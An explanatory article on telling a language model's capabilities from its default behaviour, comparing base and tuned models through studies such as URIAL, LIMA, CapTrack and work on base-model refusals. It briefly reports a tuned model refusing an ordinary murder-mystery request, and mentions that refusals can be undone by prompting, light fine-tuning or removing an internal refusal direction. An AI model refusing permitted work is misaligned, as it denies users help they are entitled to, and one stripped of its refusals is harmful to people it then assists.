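# Telling what a chat model can do from what it does by default

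## What is the difference between what a model can do and what it does by default?

In tests of large language models, a *capability* is something a model can do when testers make a stated effort to bring it out. *Default behaviour* is what the model does, and how often, without that effort. The distinction matters most when people compare a model before and after it becomes a chat assistant. A *base model* has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A *tuned model* is the same network after *post-training*, the further training that makes it an assistant. Tuned models usually score higher on tests, and researchers dispute how much of the difference is new ability.

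Suppose someone types "What is the capital of Australia?" into both. The tuned model replies that it is Canberra. The base model might well write "What is the capital of New Zealand? What is the capital of Fiji?" and keep listing questions, so a marker looking for "Canberra" gives it zero.

That zero is poor evidence about what the base model knows. A bare geography question often comes from a quiz sheet, where the next line is another question, so continuing with another question is a reasonable prediction. If the prompt first gives a few solved examples, each with "Answer:" and the right city, the same network will probably write "Canberra".

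### From continuing text to answering questions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns those scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. Near zero, almost all the probability goes to the top-scoring token; higher values spread it more evenly across tokens. A sampling program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. So one prompt has many possible continuations, and each output is only one of them.

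Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, take the model to be the scoring function alone. They treat the prompt, the temperature and the sampling rule as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where an expert inspects vases. They admit that this is partly a convention, but it is useful because it lets us say that the same model does badly under some conditions and well under others.

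The prompt is the condition that matters most for a base model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats the prompt as an observation, meaning that the model's predictions reflect whatever situation most likely produced the text so far. Few-shot prompting uses this by placing solved examples before the question, which makes an answer the likely continuation. A *prompted base model* is a base model with unchanged weights whose prompt contains instructions, example dialogues or both.

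Post-training commonly starts with demonstrations, which are pairs of a request and a good response. The model still learns to predict the next token, but only the response tokens count towards the objective. Developers then often have people compare two responses and train the model to make the preferred kind more likely. They do this either through a separate model trained to predict the preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or directly from the pairs (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). A further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses a program to check each sampled answer, such as a number or a piece of code, and reinforces the answers that pass. During post-training the model also learns a *chat template*, the markers that separate user, system and assistant text.

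### Capability needs a budget

Whether the base model above can name capital cities depends on how much help it gets. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". The protocol has to set limits on how many prompts the tester may try, how many samples they may draw, which tools the model has, and whether they may train it a little. *Elicitation* is any method of getting a model, within those limits, to show a capability it may already have. The same network that can't name the capital when given one bare question and one sample can name it when given a handful of solved examples.

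A capability claim must also specify the inputs it covers. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) formally defines a model *f* as having capability *g* over a set of inputs *A* if *f* behaves approximately like *g* on *A*. For example, a base model that gets twenty famous capitals right has given evidence that it knows famous capitals, but this doesn't establish that it knows capitals in general. The paper also distinguishes between claims that a capability is absent, partly present, or robustly present.

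A model's default behaviour is how often it does something in a given setting. For an assistant, the obvious setting is its own chat template and the system prompt it ships with, but a base model has no comparable setting. A bare question is only one of many possible settings, and it suits the assistant.

When an elicitation budget includes light training, it is hard to tell whether the training reveals an ability or adds one. Harding and Sharadin count the fine-tuned network as a different model from the original. They still accept that if a model learns a task with very little computation, relative to its original training, this is indirect evidence that it already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of training required could measure how hard the capability is to elicit. On this view, the difference between eliciting a capability and teaching it is a matter of degree.

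### Why a success proves more than a failure

If a model answers a fair range of questions well under some prompt, it has the capability within any testing budget that includes that prompt. A failure rules out only the method that failed, so to show that the capability is absent, a tester has to make it plausible that no other method within the budget would have worked.

Cognitive scientists have long drawn a related distinction between *competence*, the underlying capacity, and *performance*, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. The terms come from Noam Chomsky's linguistics. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) applies them to language models and, following the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf, lists reasons why performance may fall short: extra task demands, computational limits, and interference between mechanisms inside the network. Spelling questions are a simple example.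 A model may receive "strawberry" as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", and if it has no direct access to the letters, its problem is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

Output format is another extra demand that base models often fail to meet. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which asks what a character with mistaken information will think. A base model that can't reply in the required format may still show the competence in the probabilities it assigns to the alternative completions.

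Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) describe a failure of this kind in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*. Their team at Baidu continued the pre-training of a model and saw nearly every benchmark improve, but the score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell by 46.82% relative to the starting checkpoint. The outputs showed that the model frequently gave the correct answer and then kept writing, which can easily cause errors in an *answer extractor*, the program that finds the final answer in a model's text. The cause was a training setting that had switched off learning on the token that ends a text. When the team switched that learning back on without changing the data, the BBH score rose from 25.14 to 66.44, above the starting checkpoint's score, so the earlier drop did not reflect a collapse in reasoning.

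The same team's starting checkpoint failed more persistently on the 2026 problems of AIME, an American mathematics contest, producing no correct answer to any problem even in 128 samples. This is much stronger evidence of inability than one failed attempt, but it doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies the usual statistical rule to this case, which puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval at about 3/128, or 2.3%. A model with a true success rate of 1% on a problem would fail all 128 attempts more than a quarter of the time.

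A model can also answer correctly without having the ability being tested. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34. The model writes 57, which is correct, but only because it followed the instruction. Memorised test data is a more realistic cause, and they cite a finding that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset of causes and effects. To show an ability, a model therefore has to keep succeeding when the question changes. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) scores models on paired versions of a problem and checks whether their answers are both correct and the same across the pair. On the longest chains of "in front of" and "behind" relations, GPT-4.1 averaged 73.1% accuracy but got both versions right only 56.8% of the time.

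### What would it mean for a base model to try?

Harding and Sharadin build these points into a definition. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". In the full version, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, its output succeeds whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. They put "tried" in quotation marks and do not assume that models have intentions.

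They offer a behavioural test for whether an output counts as an attempt at the task. The output should change when something that matters to the task changes, such as 23 becoming 24, but stay the same when "plus" replaces "+". The "output 57" case fails this test when the numbers change. An evaluator then runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that don't count as attempts, and scores the rest. The base model's list of further quiz questions is therefore discarded rather than marked wrong. They acknowledge that if the evaluator discards most of the outputs, the remaining ones provide very little evidence.

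The account fits a chat assistant better than a base model. Given a prompt that looks like a weak pupil's homework, a base model might name Sydney as the capital of Australia and Toronto as the capital of Canada, and give the same answers when the questions are reworded. The better explanation is that the model is continuing a weak pupil's homework, and doing it well. The behavioural test would instead count these answers as genuine attempts to answer correctly that failed. Harding and Sharadin concede that a purely behavioural test can't distinguish between aims that lead to the same behaviour, and that doing so may require looking inside the network.

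Their definition still holds in the example, because it requires only that attempts succeed under *some* set of conditions, and a prompt that looks like an answer key would provide one. For base models, then, applying the definition is mostly a matter of searching over prompts, and the notion of trying adds little. That is a reason to prefer the simpler definition by budget.

The idea of trying is more useful for describing what post-training changes. Harding and Sharadin argue that RLHF mostly leaves capabilities alone and changes how often a model attempts things. For example, an assistant that refuses to write hate speech can still write it if given suitable prompts or a little further training. They also point out that RLHF updates the network very little compared with pre-training, and that its algorithms penalise large departures from the original model. These are good reasons in the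 case of 2024 refusal training, but they apply less well to post-training in general, because current pipelines use amounts of data comparable to early pre-training (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, *CapTrack*, 2026).

The account also has trouble with an extreme case, a model tuned so well that no prompt ever produces hate speech. The conditional "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true of this model, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin therefore require that the action be practically available to the model, which they measure by the probability of the outputs that would carry it out. This brings probability back into the definition of ability, so a behaviour too rare to find with any realistic budget no longer counts as a capability.

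Even with assistants, it takes extra work to tell whether a model can't do something or just doesn't do it by default, because the text looks the same either way. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, probed 22 models on the criteria their replies had missed. Only 4.1% of the lost score came from models that could not tell a passage that met the criterion from one that did not. But when a model was given its own account of what was missing and replied again, the new reply met the criterion just 53.2% of the time. A model can therefore recognise a good reply without reliably being able to produce one.

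### CapTrack: can, will and how

Thede and colleagues built a test suite, CapTrack, around this distinction. It sorts 28 existing benchmarks, some of them adapted, into three groups. CAN covers what a model can do under ideal prompting, WILL covers what it tends to do by default, and HOW covers how reliably it follows instructions and keeps to formats. They further trained seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on mixtures of general and legal or medical data, and measured how each had changed from its released version.

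| Group | What it covers | Change after training on demonstrations, legal data |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | Knowledge, reasoning, grounding, robustness | Knowledge: Llama −4.3%, Gemma −11.3%. Multilingual tasks: Llama −29.4% |
| WILL | Willingness to answer, coverage, style | Verbosity: Qwen −3.4%, Llama −35.8%, Gemma −39.3% |
| HOW | Instructions, formats, tools, multi-turn consistency | Instruction following: Qwen −2.1%, Gemma −2.9%, Llama −13.5% |

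With data size, domain mix and learning rate matched, training on demonstrations lowered the average score by 12.66%, compared with 2.71% for DPO. Standard benchmarks could miss these changes. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on a general knowledge test and 0.7% on an instruction-following test but lost 16.4% on multilingual robustness.

CapTrack is good evidence that further training can change a model's defaults a lot while barely changing its knowledge scores. It is weaker evidence about how base models differ from tuned ones, because all seven models were already assistants at the start. The CAN scores are meant to reflect "ideal prompting", but they come from fixed prompts at temperature zero, and nobody searched for the best prompt for each model. Some of the lost multilingual ability might therefore return with a better prompt.

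Thede and colleagues give another reason to be careful with the WILL numbers, which is that a change in default behaviour need not be a loss. Lawyers, for example, may want shorter answers. One of the largest falls, 54.9% for Gemma, comes from a test that cuts the question off the end of a long prompt and counts how often the model attempts a response instead of refusing. Refusing seems defensible when the prompt contains no question.

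### Three claims that people run together

When a tuned model beats its base model on a test, people tend to say that post-training made it "better". They may mean that it is more useful as shipped. The capital-city example supports that claim, because the user gets an answer without writing worked examples, whatever the base model could have done with help. Comparing default behaviour is enough to establish the claim, provided the test setting resembles how people use the model.

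They may mean that it is more reliable, doing more consistently what the base model did some of the time. A single pass rate can't show this. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives a made-up example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. One model solves nine tasks every time. A second solves six every time and the other four never, so it has lost tasks compared with the first. A third solves nine tasks on some attempts but none on all four, so it can still do what the first does, but less reliably. The second and third can both have a pass rate of 60%. Repeated attempts at each task are needed to tell them apart, and to show that post-training has turned occasional successes into regular ones.

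Or they may mean that the tuned model can do something the base model could not do within the stated budget. This claim relies on the base model's failures as evidence, so it requires a serious effort to make the base model succeed, using prompts that suit it, enough samples, and an extractor that recognises a right answer even when the model keeps writing after it. The quiz-sheet zero doesn't support this claim, but finding no correct answer in 128 samples on a contest problem is initial evidence for it.

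## Why can a prompted base model pass for a chat assistant, and where does the likeness end?

A base model's training text contains many examples of people being helpful, such as forum threads with good answers, interviews with experts, manuals, and exam keys with worked solutions. When a prompt looks like the opening of such a text, a helpful reply is the likely continuation, so the base model writes one.

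*In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) measured how much prompting can improve a base model's responses. It tested the 13-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 2 on 300 requests for things such as creative writing and brainstorming. GPT-4 compared the responses with those of text-davinci-003, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Given only the request, the base model won 11.4% of the time. Han then placed about nine answered requests before each new one, chosen for their similarity to it, with the words "Here's an example answer" before each reply. The win rate rose to 78.4% without any change to the model's weights. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 reached 84.1%.

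Randomly chosen examples from the same pool gave 62.9%, so roughly three quarters of the gain came from showing the model that requests in this text are followed by answers. The rest came from showing it answers to similar requests.

The prompted model was less consistent than these averages suggest. When Han asked for a brutal roast full of swearing, it sometimes declined politely and sometimes wrote the insults. Han suspects the examples in the prompt caused this. The replies in those examples came from ChatGPT, which had refused some of the dubious requests and answered the harmless ones, so the model had seen both refusals and answers.

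### The assistant prompt of 2021

The method is older than ChatGPT. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues put 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words, before the user's message. The assistant in these conversations was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of them wrote the prompt quickly, before the team at Anthropic had built any tests to tune it against.

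None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the prompted models still often avoided harmful behaviour, and the larger ones did so more on the team's tests. One would expect this from a model that continues text. Someone who has been considerate through 14 conversations is unlikely to explain how to build a bomb in the next, and a large model was trained on enough writing about people to predict that.

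The prompt's effect on capability also depended on model size, which ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On two tests of writing Python functions, the prompt raised the scores of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models but lowered those of the small models, which it seemed to confuse. On Lambada, a test of predicting missing words, it lowered scores slightly at every size, though formatting details unrelated to the prompt changed them much more.

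A prompt of this length takes up room in the model's input and costs computation every time. Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations is not a substitute, because it changes what text the model expects in general. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on the list does not expect to see 64 straight away. They therefore introduced *context distillation*, which trains a copy of the model to minimise

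L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the copy. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they match. The original model receives X with the prompt in front, the copy receives X alone, and training moves the copy's predictions towards the original's. After training, the copy behaves without the prompt roughly as the original does with it. People who chatted with both preferred the prompted original only slightly more often, about 53% of the time.

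Context distillation trains a copy of a model to behave by default as the original does when prompted. The copy's weights change, but it learns only how the original already behaved when prompted with 4,600 words of dialogue. A change in the weights therefore doesn't prove that a model has gained a new capability, even when its default behaviour changes completely.

Askell and colleagues expected prompting to have limits. They worried that a prompted model can only imitate some blend of its training text. For example, a model that convincingly imitates a human assistant might offer to book a flight, which it can't do. To be honest about its abilities, the model has to write something different from what a human assistant would.

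OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) was an early test of how far a prompt could close the gap. It compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version of the same network tuned on human feedback. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT's output 85 ± 3% of the time, or 71 ± 4% when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions. The prompt thus cut the odds in InstructGPT's favor from nearly 6 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1, which closed a good part of the gap but still left a clear preference for InstructGPT.

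It is hard to tell how much of that remainder was ability, because people judge answers on manner as well as substance. In the same study, they also preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the bare 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, though few would conclude that the smaller model could do more.

### GPT-4's exams and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Exams with fixed answers avoid that difficulty. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams before and after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%, so OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially altered the base model's capability.

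The prompt suited a base model. The printed example begins with the words "ANSWER KEY" and gives five solved problems, each with an explanation and the letter of the answer, before the problem to be solved. This made a correct solution a natural continuation. OpenAI had also refined its method on separate practice exams before running most of the final ones.

Scores on individual exams changed more than the average did, rising on 13 exams and falling on 15. AP Chemistry went from 58.3% to 71.7%, AP Microeconomics from 90.0% to 76.7%, and AMC 12, a school mathematics contest, from 20% to 32%. These tests are short. AMC 12 has 25 questions, so the rise there amounts to three more correct answers. The exams can't show whether RLHF helped with chemistry and hurt economics, but they do make a large general gain in exam knowledge unlikely. They don't cover longer written answers, which OpenAI considered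 hard to compare fairly because its method for sampling them probably favoured a model that follows instructions. The result also may not hold for later methods, since it dates from a time when post-training relied mostly on demonstrations and human preferences.

Two months later, *LIMA* (2023) named the general idea the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pre-training, and alignment, meaning the post-training that makes an assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small number of examples should be enough. *LIMA* fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 requests on varied subjects, with responses in one consistent assistant style. According to an expert's answer in *OpenScholar* (2024), a study of automated literature reviews,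 people judged LIMA's responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

That is a striking result for 1,000 examples, but it supports the hypothesis only indirectly. People still preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases, and GPT-4 started from a different base model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training. If post-training only teaches style, a small dataset should be enough to make a decent assistant, but the same result would be possible if a larger dataset taught more than style.

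The idea spread quickly anyway. By the end of that month, Schmidt's (2023) university lecture slides, *Chain of thought prompting, Instruction tuning*, listed "(Almost) all capabilities come from the base model" as the current consensus, alongside a warning that research on chatbots had produced many contradictory findings.

Part of the later dispute comes from the wording. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" have no precise meaning in the hypothesis. Supporters have variously offered evidence that a few examples, changes to a few parameters, or a prompt is enough, and critics have used the same vagueness to attack the hypothesis. The paper proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of something by the length of the shortest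 program that produces it. This measure could in principle compare a prompt, a small dataset and a small weight change on one scale.

### URIAL: comparing the models token by token

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence. They recorded a tuned model's answer to a question, taking the most probable token at every step. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and noted where it ranked the tuned model's next token. They called the position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

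Across 1,000 questions comparing Llama 2 7B with its chat version, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens were unshifted, meaning they were the base model's top choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Lin and colleagues put the shifted share at 5–7% for three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, slightly below the 7.8% those averages imply. The words that shifted most expressed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "cannot" and "sorry". In an answer about the Chihuahua, the breed's name and most of the facts about its size were unshifted.

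The shifts were also concentrated near the start of the response. After about five tokens, the tuned model's chosen token ranked, on average, within the base model's top five. When Lin and colleagues gave the base model the opening "Thank you for asking! The", it continued with a fluent answer.

These figures are good evidence that the two models share most of their factual knowledge, but they make the models look more alike than they are. At every position, the base model was given the tuned model's answer up to that point, so it never had to continue from its own earlier choices. Much of any English text is also easy to predict, so even two unrelated language models would agree on many tokens. The few disagreements can matter a lot. At a disagreement rate of 6%, a 200-token answer contains 12 tokens that the base model would probably not have chosen, and one of them may determine whether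 the answer begins with "I cannot" or whether a sum is correct.

Lin and colleagues next tried to supply the missing style through a prompt alone. They called the method URIAL. The prompt has 1,011 tokens and begins with a general description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Three example dialogues follow:

- One asks for common types of renewable energy.
- Another asks how a detective can get a suspect to confess without violating the suspect's rights.
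- The last asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole some money. The reply comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something better to do.

The answers follow a pattern the team had noticed in ChatGPT. They open by restating the question in a friendly way, go through numbered points where suitable, and end with a short summary. The prompt is the same for every request.

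The team compiled 1,000 requests to test URIAL. GPT-4 scored the replies to 800 of them on a 1-to-5 scale for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT scored the replies to the other 200, which were harmful requests, for safety. The table shows the averages over all six qualities.

| Model | Base, request in a plain template | Base with URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
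| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |

On the two stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than the official tuned version. Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18 with ordinary examples and plain answers, so the restyled answers and the opening description accounted for most of the gain. Mistral scored 4.64 with another set of three dialogues, which suggests that the exact choice of topics matters little. The tuned models also had faults that the prompted ones lacked. Mistral's tuned version denied that Facebook had changed its corporate name, while the base model with URIAL answered correctly. The tuned Llama 2 70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

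*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) concludes from such imitations that if a natural-language prompt can consistently evoke a capacity, it is reasonable to say that the model has it. This agrees with defining capability by a testing budget. But the prompt can also contribute to the result. A thousand tokens can hold a good deal of what people learned about pleasing users, though not much knowledge of the world. The imitations in that paper came closest to the tuned model when the prompt contained the tuned model's own responses to similar questions, and URIAL's answers copy a style that OpenAI had arrived at through post-training.

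The scores also depend on which qualities the test measures. Five of the six describe a pleasant and informative reply, and URIAL's dialogues are designed to produce such replies. Lin and colleagues found that the open models, including those with URIAL, were weaker than OpenAI's at coding and mathematics. They accept that tuning may still be necessary for both, and for interactive agents.

### Following instructions without seeing any

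It takes surprisingly little to make a base model follow instructions. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports three experiments that leave out most of what instruction training normally includes.

In one experiment, base models followed instructions after being trained on good responses with the instructions removed. Another experiment trained models on a single narrow task, such as writing poems from titles or turning English requests into short Python programs. These models wrote poems or code when a request resembled their training data, and answered other requests in the ordinary way. The last experiment used no example data. A simple adapter built from hand-written rules made small changes to the base model's output probabilities, and the model then followed instructions, although the rules had no obvious connection to instructions.

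If the training data never pairs a request with its answer, the model can't have learned from that data how to match the two. The base model must already have been able to match them, and the training made it more likely to do so. These experiments are therefore stronger evidence than LIMA for the view that instruction following comes from pre-training. They test only whether a model responds to what someone asked, so they don't establish how good the responses can become.

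A prompt can have the same effect. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested the questions and answers from URIAL's three dialogues separately on Mistral 7B v0.2. They used the first-turn score of MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 marks out of 10. The model scored 6.94 with the answers alone, almost the same as its 6.99 with the full dialogues. With the questions alone it scored 5.90, worse than its 6.52 with no examples, presumably because a list of unanswered questions makes another unanswered question more likely.

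Pairing questions with the wrong answers made the score much lower. It fell to 5.04 when Zhao and colleagues moved each answer to the next question, and to 4.13 when they used answers from unrelated kinds of task. So the model can do without the questions, but it copies a mismatch between questions and answers if there is one in the prompt.

### Base models that have read chatbot transcripts

Chatbot output has become common on the web since late 2022, and some developers now deliberately add instruction data to pre-training. A recent base model may therefore have learned some of its assistant behaviour from earlier assistants.

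Refusals are a useful test, because many people assumed that models learn them only in post-training. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (*Base LLMs Refuse Too*, 2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions, and counted the replies that opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests. The researchers caution against relying too much on the exact rates, since small edits to the prompt can change a base model's output considerably.

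The team then averaged the models' internal activations on harmful requests, subtracted the average on harmless ones, and called the difference the refusal direction. When they added it to the base models' activations, the models refused more than 88% of harmful requests. Removing it from the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B eliminated nearly all refusals. A direction taken from the chat model also worked in the base model, which suggests that chat training had mostly strengthened an existing mechanism.

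Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 both postdate ChatGPT. Modern pre-training data may also be filtered or partly synthetic, a problem Lawrence Chan raised in a comment on the post. Commenters cited the technical report for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, which lists "high-quality multi-task instruction data" and text generated by earlier Qwen models among the pre-training material. Google had filtered unwanted or unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data. Nobody in the discussion knew exactly what had gone into Qwen 1.5, but its base version responded normally to the tuned model's chat template. Gemma 2's base version mostly repeated the request or produced nonsense until the team altered the template.

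LLaMA 1 7B, the remaining model, helps separate the two explanations. Its web text dates from before November 2022, but it still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, whereas its chat version produced long moral explanations, and removing the refusal direction didn't stop them. A check in the comments found that Pythia 12B, a base model with openly documented training data, refused 13% of the requests under a plain template. With a system prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, often by claiming not to understand.

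Base models can refuse requests without having read any ChatGPT transcripts, which is unsurprising if careful people in ordinary text sometimes say no. They can also imitate an assistant without such transcripts, since GPT-3 and Anthropic's 2021 models did so when prompted, before any ChatGPT text existed. Chat text and filtering probably explain why newer base models refuse so much like finished assistants.

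A recent base model is harder to compare with its tuned version if the developer has moved instruction data into pre-training. What the model learned from that data then counts as part of the base model, so the measured effect of post-training shrinks even though the developer used the same data, only earlier.

### Where URIAL falls behind

Zhao and colleagues tried URIAL on more base models, including the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI let them access for research. Each MT-Bench item has a question and a follow-up, with a separate score for each turn.

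| Model | URIAL, turn 1 | Tuned, turn 1 | URIAL, turn 2 | Tuned, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned version on the first turn only with Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which were in the original study. On most of the newer models it trailed by a point or more, though on Mistral's larger Mixtral 8x22B the gap was only half a point (8.28 against 8.78). From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the first-turn score with URIAL rose only from 7.61 to 7.71, while the tuned version's rose from 7.37 to 8.96. URIAL's early wins seem partly due to weak tuned versions, because Meta's and Mistral's tuned models improved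 a great deal soon afterwards. The newer base models had probably also been trained on more chatbot text, but that didn't close the gap.

Part of URIAL's success also came from the sampling settings. Lin and colleagues used a temperature of zero and a repetition penalty. With those settings, the base model of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. The base model did much worse under other settings, while the tuned model scored about the same under all of them. One effect of post-training on this model was therefore to make good answers less dependent on careful sampling.

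The gap is largest on the second turn. GPT-4's base model dropped from 7.96 to 5.04 on the follow-up question, while the tuned model stayed at about 9. URIAL's dialogues each contain one question and one answer, so the prompt has no example of a follow-up. Zhao and colleagues therefore wrote a version with two-turn dialogues, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more two-turn dialogues and a marker between the examples raised it to 6.71. That closes more than half of the gap to the tuned model's 7.73, so much of the original gap came from the prompt rather than the base model's limits.

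Adding more single-turn examples helped only when the examples were high-quality, and the gains levelled off after 10 to 30 of them, whereas in tasks such as translation and summarisation more examples keep helping. Choosing examples well helped more than adding many. An automatic search for three extra dialogues raised the first-turn MT-Bench score to 7.43 for Mistral 7B v0.2 and 7.81 for Llama 3.1 8B, within about half a point of the tuned versions. However, the search selected dialogues for raising the MT-Bench score, so these results are probably inflated.

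The team also gave base models the same examples either as a prompt or as fine-tuning data, in amounts from 3 to 4,000, to see what training adds when the information is equal. With good data, the two methods scored almost the same on the first turn. On the second turn, fine-tuning was clearly better, and the prompted models did even worse than the base model without examples. Zhao and colleagues think that prompted models stick too closely to the style of the examples in the prompt, which would explain why they do poorly on questions with an unfamiliar form.

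### How deep does the remaining difference go?

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of post-training is a matter of style. A language model processes its input through many layers and ends with a single matrix that turns the result into a score for each token. They left all the earlier layers of the base model alone and trained only an adjustment to that final matrix:

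scores = (W + ΔW) · f(x)

Here f(x) is what the base model's earlier layers compute from the text x, W is the original matrix and ΔW is the adjustment. Chen and colleagues trained ΔW to reproduce the chat model's token probabilities. The adjustment can change which words the model favours, but not how the earlier layers relate one part of the text to another. They call what ΔW captures superficial, and the rest deep.

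The experiments compared this model with the base and chat versions of Llama 2, with URIAL, and with a base model fine-tuned on LIMA's examples. GSM is a set of school math problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether answers are true and informative.

| Version of Llama 2 | GSM, 7B | GSM, 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7% | 6.6% | 34% | 23% |
| Base with URIAL | 4.9% | 17.7% | 41% | 50% |
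| Base tuned on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 11.4% | 42% | 51% |
| Base with new final matrix | 14.0% | 22.6% | 66% | 55% |
| Chat | 23.0% | 32.4% | 68% | 71% |

The new matrix recovered 58% of the chat model's gain in mathematics, 78% of its gain on TruthfulQA, and all of its gain on harmful requests. The 7-billion-parameter base model had a harm score of 3.84, while the adjusted model and the chat model both scored 1.00. URIAL came close, at 1.29. This fits with the refusals that Kissane and colleagues found in base models, which mean that post-training mostly has to make refusals more common.

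One worked problem shows what the final matrix did not capture. A customer buys pastries for $204, $160 and $330. The base model added up the prices per dozen and got $203. The adjusted model set out the steps in the chat model's orderly way and found all three amounts, but gave their sum as $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694. At the first digit of that total, the base model would have put an 8 where the chat model put a 6. Lin and colleagues' method would count that digit as one shifted or marginal token among many, although it determines whether the answer is correct.

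Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is more than superficial, and that the part that isn't superficial involves reasoning and the use of context. The experiment shows that the chat model's advantage in mathematics lies partly in the earlier layers, but not that the advantage is a new capability. Training can strengthen something in the middle layers that a better prompt would also have brought out, and the base model never had a prompt suited to mathematics. URIAL's standard dialogues contain no arithmetic, yet they raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 6.6% to 17.7%, more than two fifths of the way to the chat model's. Worked mathematics problems might well have raised it further.

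In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) compared instruction-tuned models with base models that were given examples of the task. They tuned 90 models, based on Llama 2 and Mistral, on a mixture of 37 existing language tasks, and evaluated them on both tasks from that mixture and new ones. Without examples, the base Llama 2 13B scored close to chance. With examples, its scores correlated significantly with those of the tuned models, so tasks that were hard for one tended to be hard for the other. The researchers conclude that pre-training data limits what tuned models can do, as it does for base models, and that the tuning data also has some influence.

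The correlation is informative, but it doesn't show that the base model's abilities limit the tuned model's. If tuning added twenty points on every task, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, even though the tuned models would solve many problems that the base models could not. Bigoulaeva and colleagues avoid comparing the scores directly, because a tuned model has learned from far more examples than fit in a prompt and would score higher for that reason alone. They also tuned the models to imitate answers from existing datasets and did not use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which can reinforce solutions that the model never saw in an example.

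## How does the prompt format change the result?

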